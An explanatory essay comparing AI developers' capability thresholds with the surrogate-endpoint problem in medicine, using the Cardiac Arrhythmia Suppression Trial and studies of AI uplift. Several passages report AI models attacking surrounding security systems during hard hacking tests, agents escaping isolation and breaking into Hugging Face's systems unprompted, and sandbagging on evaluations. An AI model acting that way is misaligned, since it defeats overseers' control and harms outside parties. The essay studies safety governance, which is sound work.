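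Doubling the rate is a demanding test. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as effective. The total gain is 3 × 3, or ninefold. Two normal years give 9 × 9, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms must supply the other factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. An AI system that doubled the pace of algorithmic progress would bring the total gain to 3 × 9, or 27-fold, which is one and a half normal years of overall progress.

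### Why companies test for ability

Companies can test a model's abilities before release, but they can only count the harm afterwards. Most of the harms in these frameworks have never happened, so there are no records of them. The amount of harm also depends on things a company doesn't control, such as how well hospitals defend their networks and what its rivals have already released.

If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change, and that its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. The same capability level can therefore come with different safeguards at different times.

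OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that tests can measure abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". This is the right requirement, but it is hard to check. The deep dives can show whether test scores reflect real ability, but the company mostly relies on its *threat models*, its accounts of how someone could use a model to cause harm, to link ability to harm.

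The same condition affects which dangers have thresholds at all. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list of research topics without High or Critical levels, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and nobody outside government can fully study the danger. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material, which are a better reason to worry less. A planner can't tell from a missing threshold whether a danger is small or just hard to test for.

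### Prentice's criterion

Doctors call a measure that replaces the outcome they care about a *surrogate*. A trial may need thousands of patients and several years to show that a drug prevents deaths, but only a few weeks to show that it lowers blood pressure. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice set out the conditions under which researchers can safely use the quicker measure. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and the treatment has to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. With T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, the second condition is

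P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

This means that once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate reading, learning whether the patient took the drug does not improve her estimate of his chance of dying.

A surrogate can predict deaths well and still fail this test. The next table uses invented figures for two drugs that reduce irregular heartbeats equally well. Drug A affects deaths only through that reduction, but Drug B also adds five percentage points to every patient's chance of dying.

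| | No drug | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with few irregular beats | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Death rate among patients with few | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| Death rate among patients with many | 8% | 8% | 13% |
| Overall death rate | 7.0% | 3.5% | 8.5% |

In every column, patients with few irregular beats are less likely to die than patients with many. The two drugs also have the same effect on the number of irregular beats, but drug A halves the death rate and drug B raises it.

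### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, for example, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients who had them were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing these beats saved lives.

Its organisers first gave the drugs to patients who had survived a heart attack, and kept those whose irregular beats fell by at least 80%. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue with the drug or take a placebo. So everyone who stayed on a drug had already responded well to it on the surrogate measure.

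Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 people in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

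A follow-up trial tested a third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks, 17 of the 665 patients taking it died, compared with 3 of the 660 who were not.

The drugs probably provoked fatal rhythms in damaged hearts, and doctors couldn't predict these rhythms by counting irregular beats. Doctors could still reasonably use irregular beats as a warning sign when deciding which patients to watch, but they were wrong to assume that a patient with fewer of them was safer.

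### Two models at the same level

For an AI model, the equivalent of the treatment is everything about the model and its surroundings apart from its capability, including what it tends to do without being asked, who can use it and how much it costs to run. Under Prentice's criterion, two models at the same capability level would be equally dangerous even if they differed in these respects. The companies clearly don't believe this, because they add safeguards to make capable models less dangerous. But it has to be roughly true before they add the safeguards, or they can't use the level to judge which models need the most protection.

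OpenAI's tests suggest that a model's tendencies matter a lot. In September 2026 the company designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model. Testers gave both models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

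So the less capable model was the worse one on this danger. OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about, so Astra might still misbehave in situations nobody has tested. But a planner who had only the capability levels would have expected the more capable model to be worse.

The heart trial also suggests caution about lowering a score directly. Suppose a developer removes certain biology papers from a model's training data, and the model's score on a biology test falls below the threshold. If users can paste the same papers into a conversation, the danger has fallen less than the score suggests. A model could also score low on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI lists this as a research topic and suggests that testers who suspect it should assume the highest ability the model could plausibly have. OpenAI also treats every test result as a minimum, because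 people keep finding ways to improve an existing model's performance.

### A laboratory trial with novices

A test on a computer can show that a model can explain how to do laboratory work, but CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology depend on whether an inexperienced person can do more with the model's help. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

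Researchers randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and had them attempt a series of laboratory tasks. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use the AI models available in mid-2025. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%).

These models did well on written biology tests, so anyone relying on the scores would probably have expected a bigger effect. A lack of hands-on skill may have held people back more than a lack of knowledge.

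The trial also contains hints that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, although that difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI reducing the novices' success by about a quarter to AI raising it more than two and a half times.

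The comparison of 5.2% with 6.6% is even less informative because so few people finished the whole sequence. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would fail to detect a true doubling of the completion rate about seven times in ten.

Even a precise result would apply only to the models the participants used. Later models are more capable, and people have had more practice using them. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models to learn whether the gap between test scores and laboratory results has closed, and by then companies may have released even newer ones. The trial also provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams with scientific training.

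### More code without more users

Researchers can more easily compare ability with results in software, because they can count both the work and what it produces. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study in which the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. Releases of finished software rose by 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

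A 180% increase means 2.8 times as much coding activity, and a 30% increase means 1.3 times as many releases. If both figures applied to the same programmers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity than before. Some of the extra activity may have been small changes of little value. People also have to review code and decide what to build, and users have limited time to try new programs.

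This evidence is a reason for caution about thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement depends on how much help researchers get, which is closer to coding activity than to downloads. Anthropic's doubling test measures progress itself. Anthropic explicitly distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which need not double the rate of progress. On this evidence, Anthropic's measure is better.

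But a company may need several generations of models to be sure that the trend in progress has changed, and by then the acceleration would already be under way. In a filing for investors in autumn 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration straight away and might miss one in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

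*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy counts expected as well as observed progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

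These statements are compatible, and announcing the change early is better than waiting for proof. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a test result, and it makes the company's duties less clear. Under the July policy, Anthropic needs an outside review if it publishes a heavily redacted risk report covering a *model* that has crossed this threshold. If the company crosses the threshold because of models that don't exist yet, it isn't obvious which report needs the review.

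Anthropic used to have a threshold that would have given earlier warning of the same danger. In March 2025 it split its threshold for AI research into two levels, and a model would have reached the lower one by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. The July 2026 table has no such level, though the policy says it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

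### Whether the thresholds covered the 2026 incidents

In both the laboratory and the software study, AI's measured effects were smaller than its abilities suggested. A threshold can also fail in the opposite way, by missing harm that comes by a route it doesn't cover. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes this as one of several cases of misaligned activity by its models.

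OpenAI had partly foreseen the problem. When it set the High level for cybersecurity in 2025, it warned that a model able to bypass isolation or monitoring could undermine its control of all its other risks. It required security controls during the development of High models, but it required safeguards against misaligned behaviour only for large-scale internal use, which arguably doesn't include a test.

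Testing for dangerous abilities also created some of the danger. To find out the most an attacker could get from a model, OpenAI asks its testers to use a version that almost never refuses. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards for this reason. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using in its public products at the time and believes they would have prevented the incident. If so, the company already had the protection it needed but had reserved it for released products.

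The most important abilities, such as working for long periods without direction and undermining safeguards, are on OpenAI's research list and have no thresholds. A model's skill in these areas can lead the company to strengthen its safeguards, but only once the model has also reached High or Critical in one of the three tracked categories.

Anthropic's policy would not have covered such an event much better. Its table has no row for hacking. The closest row concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and it sensibly takes into account how much people rely on a system and what the system can access, as well as its ability. But the row is about sabotage that would permanently and substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe, which is far more serious than a break-in at one company.

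It is also far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the thresholds worked as intended. But that is a weak defence, because severe harms are very rare. Reactor regulators learn a lot from near misses, and AI developers can do the same only if they record smaller failures and connect them to the larger harms. A system of capability levels gives them no obvious place to do this.

OpenAI changed its approach afterwards. For Astra, it required protection against both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. It noted that the model could take such actions during development as well as after release.

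### Thresholds as early warnings

A capability threshold can still be useful as an alarm even if most of the models that reach it would never have caused serious harm, so companies need not drop thresholds. If precautions for one model cost 20 units and would prevent a disaster costing 1,000, they are worth taking when more than one alarm in 50 is real. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger protections against biological misuse for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave novices significant help. The laboratory trial later found little effect from models of about that age, but this doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake.

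Astra shows how an alarm can help in practice. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It began monitoring every internal use of Astra that involved tools, without waiting for proof. The final decision came 25 days later, after more tests. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That cost is high but bearable even if the alarm turns out to be false.

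OpenAI's 2025 framework said that the company would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards it needed, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When the alarm came, OpenAI was still working out many of the safeguards. It paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It would have lost less time if it had settled more of the requirements in 2025.

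Thresholds are much less reliable when a company treats the absence of an alarm as evidence that a model is safe. If a model's scores stay below the chosen levels, OpenAI's safety group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical ability and recommend no further action. Suppose the tests catch 80% of the models that have reached a level, and 70% of severe harms would come from the abilities that the company tracks. If the two are independent, an alarm would come before only 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of the harms. More sensitive tests would raise the 80%, but they would also produce more false alarms and would not help with the 30% of harms that come from abilities the company doesn't track.

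### Changes to the frameworks in 2026

Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

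In most rows of the new table, the recommendation for a developer whose model crosses a threshold is to make a strong argument that the model will not cause a catastrophe. This deals with part of the surrogate problem, because the argument can cover the model's tendencies, access and safeguards. But outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a company has kept to the policy, and Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument.

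Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI welcomed the reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, GovAI preferred a company to be honest about what it can do rather than make promises it would not keep.

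OpenAI moved in a similar direction after the Hugging Face incident, saying in August that it needed a broader approach than its framework provided. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though the company admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as the ones in those industries.

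By November, OpenAI was also reviewing each model before staff could use it outside research, and again before release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now believes developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access. The safeguards therefore depend on where a model is and what it can reach, as well as on its capability level. The July incident had shown that safeguards of this kind were missing.

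On 30 November, OpenAI went further and proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each one. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

To decide when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI suggested using *perplexity*, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces that actually came next, then

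perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Developers can calculate perplexity with little computation during training, well before they know what the finished model can do, so it could give an earlier warning than a hacking test.

Perplexity is also less directly related to harm than any of the measures the companies use now. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different abilities, and a developer could make a model much more capable without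 crossing the threshold. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published so far, because they come from the company's internal code.
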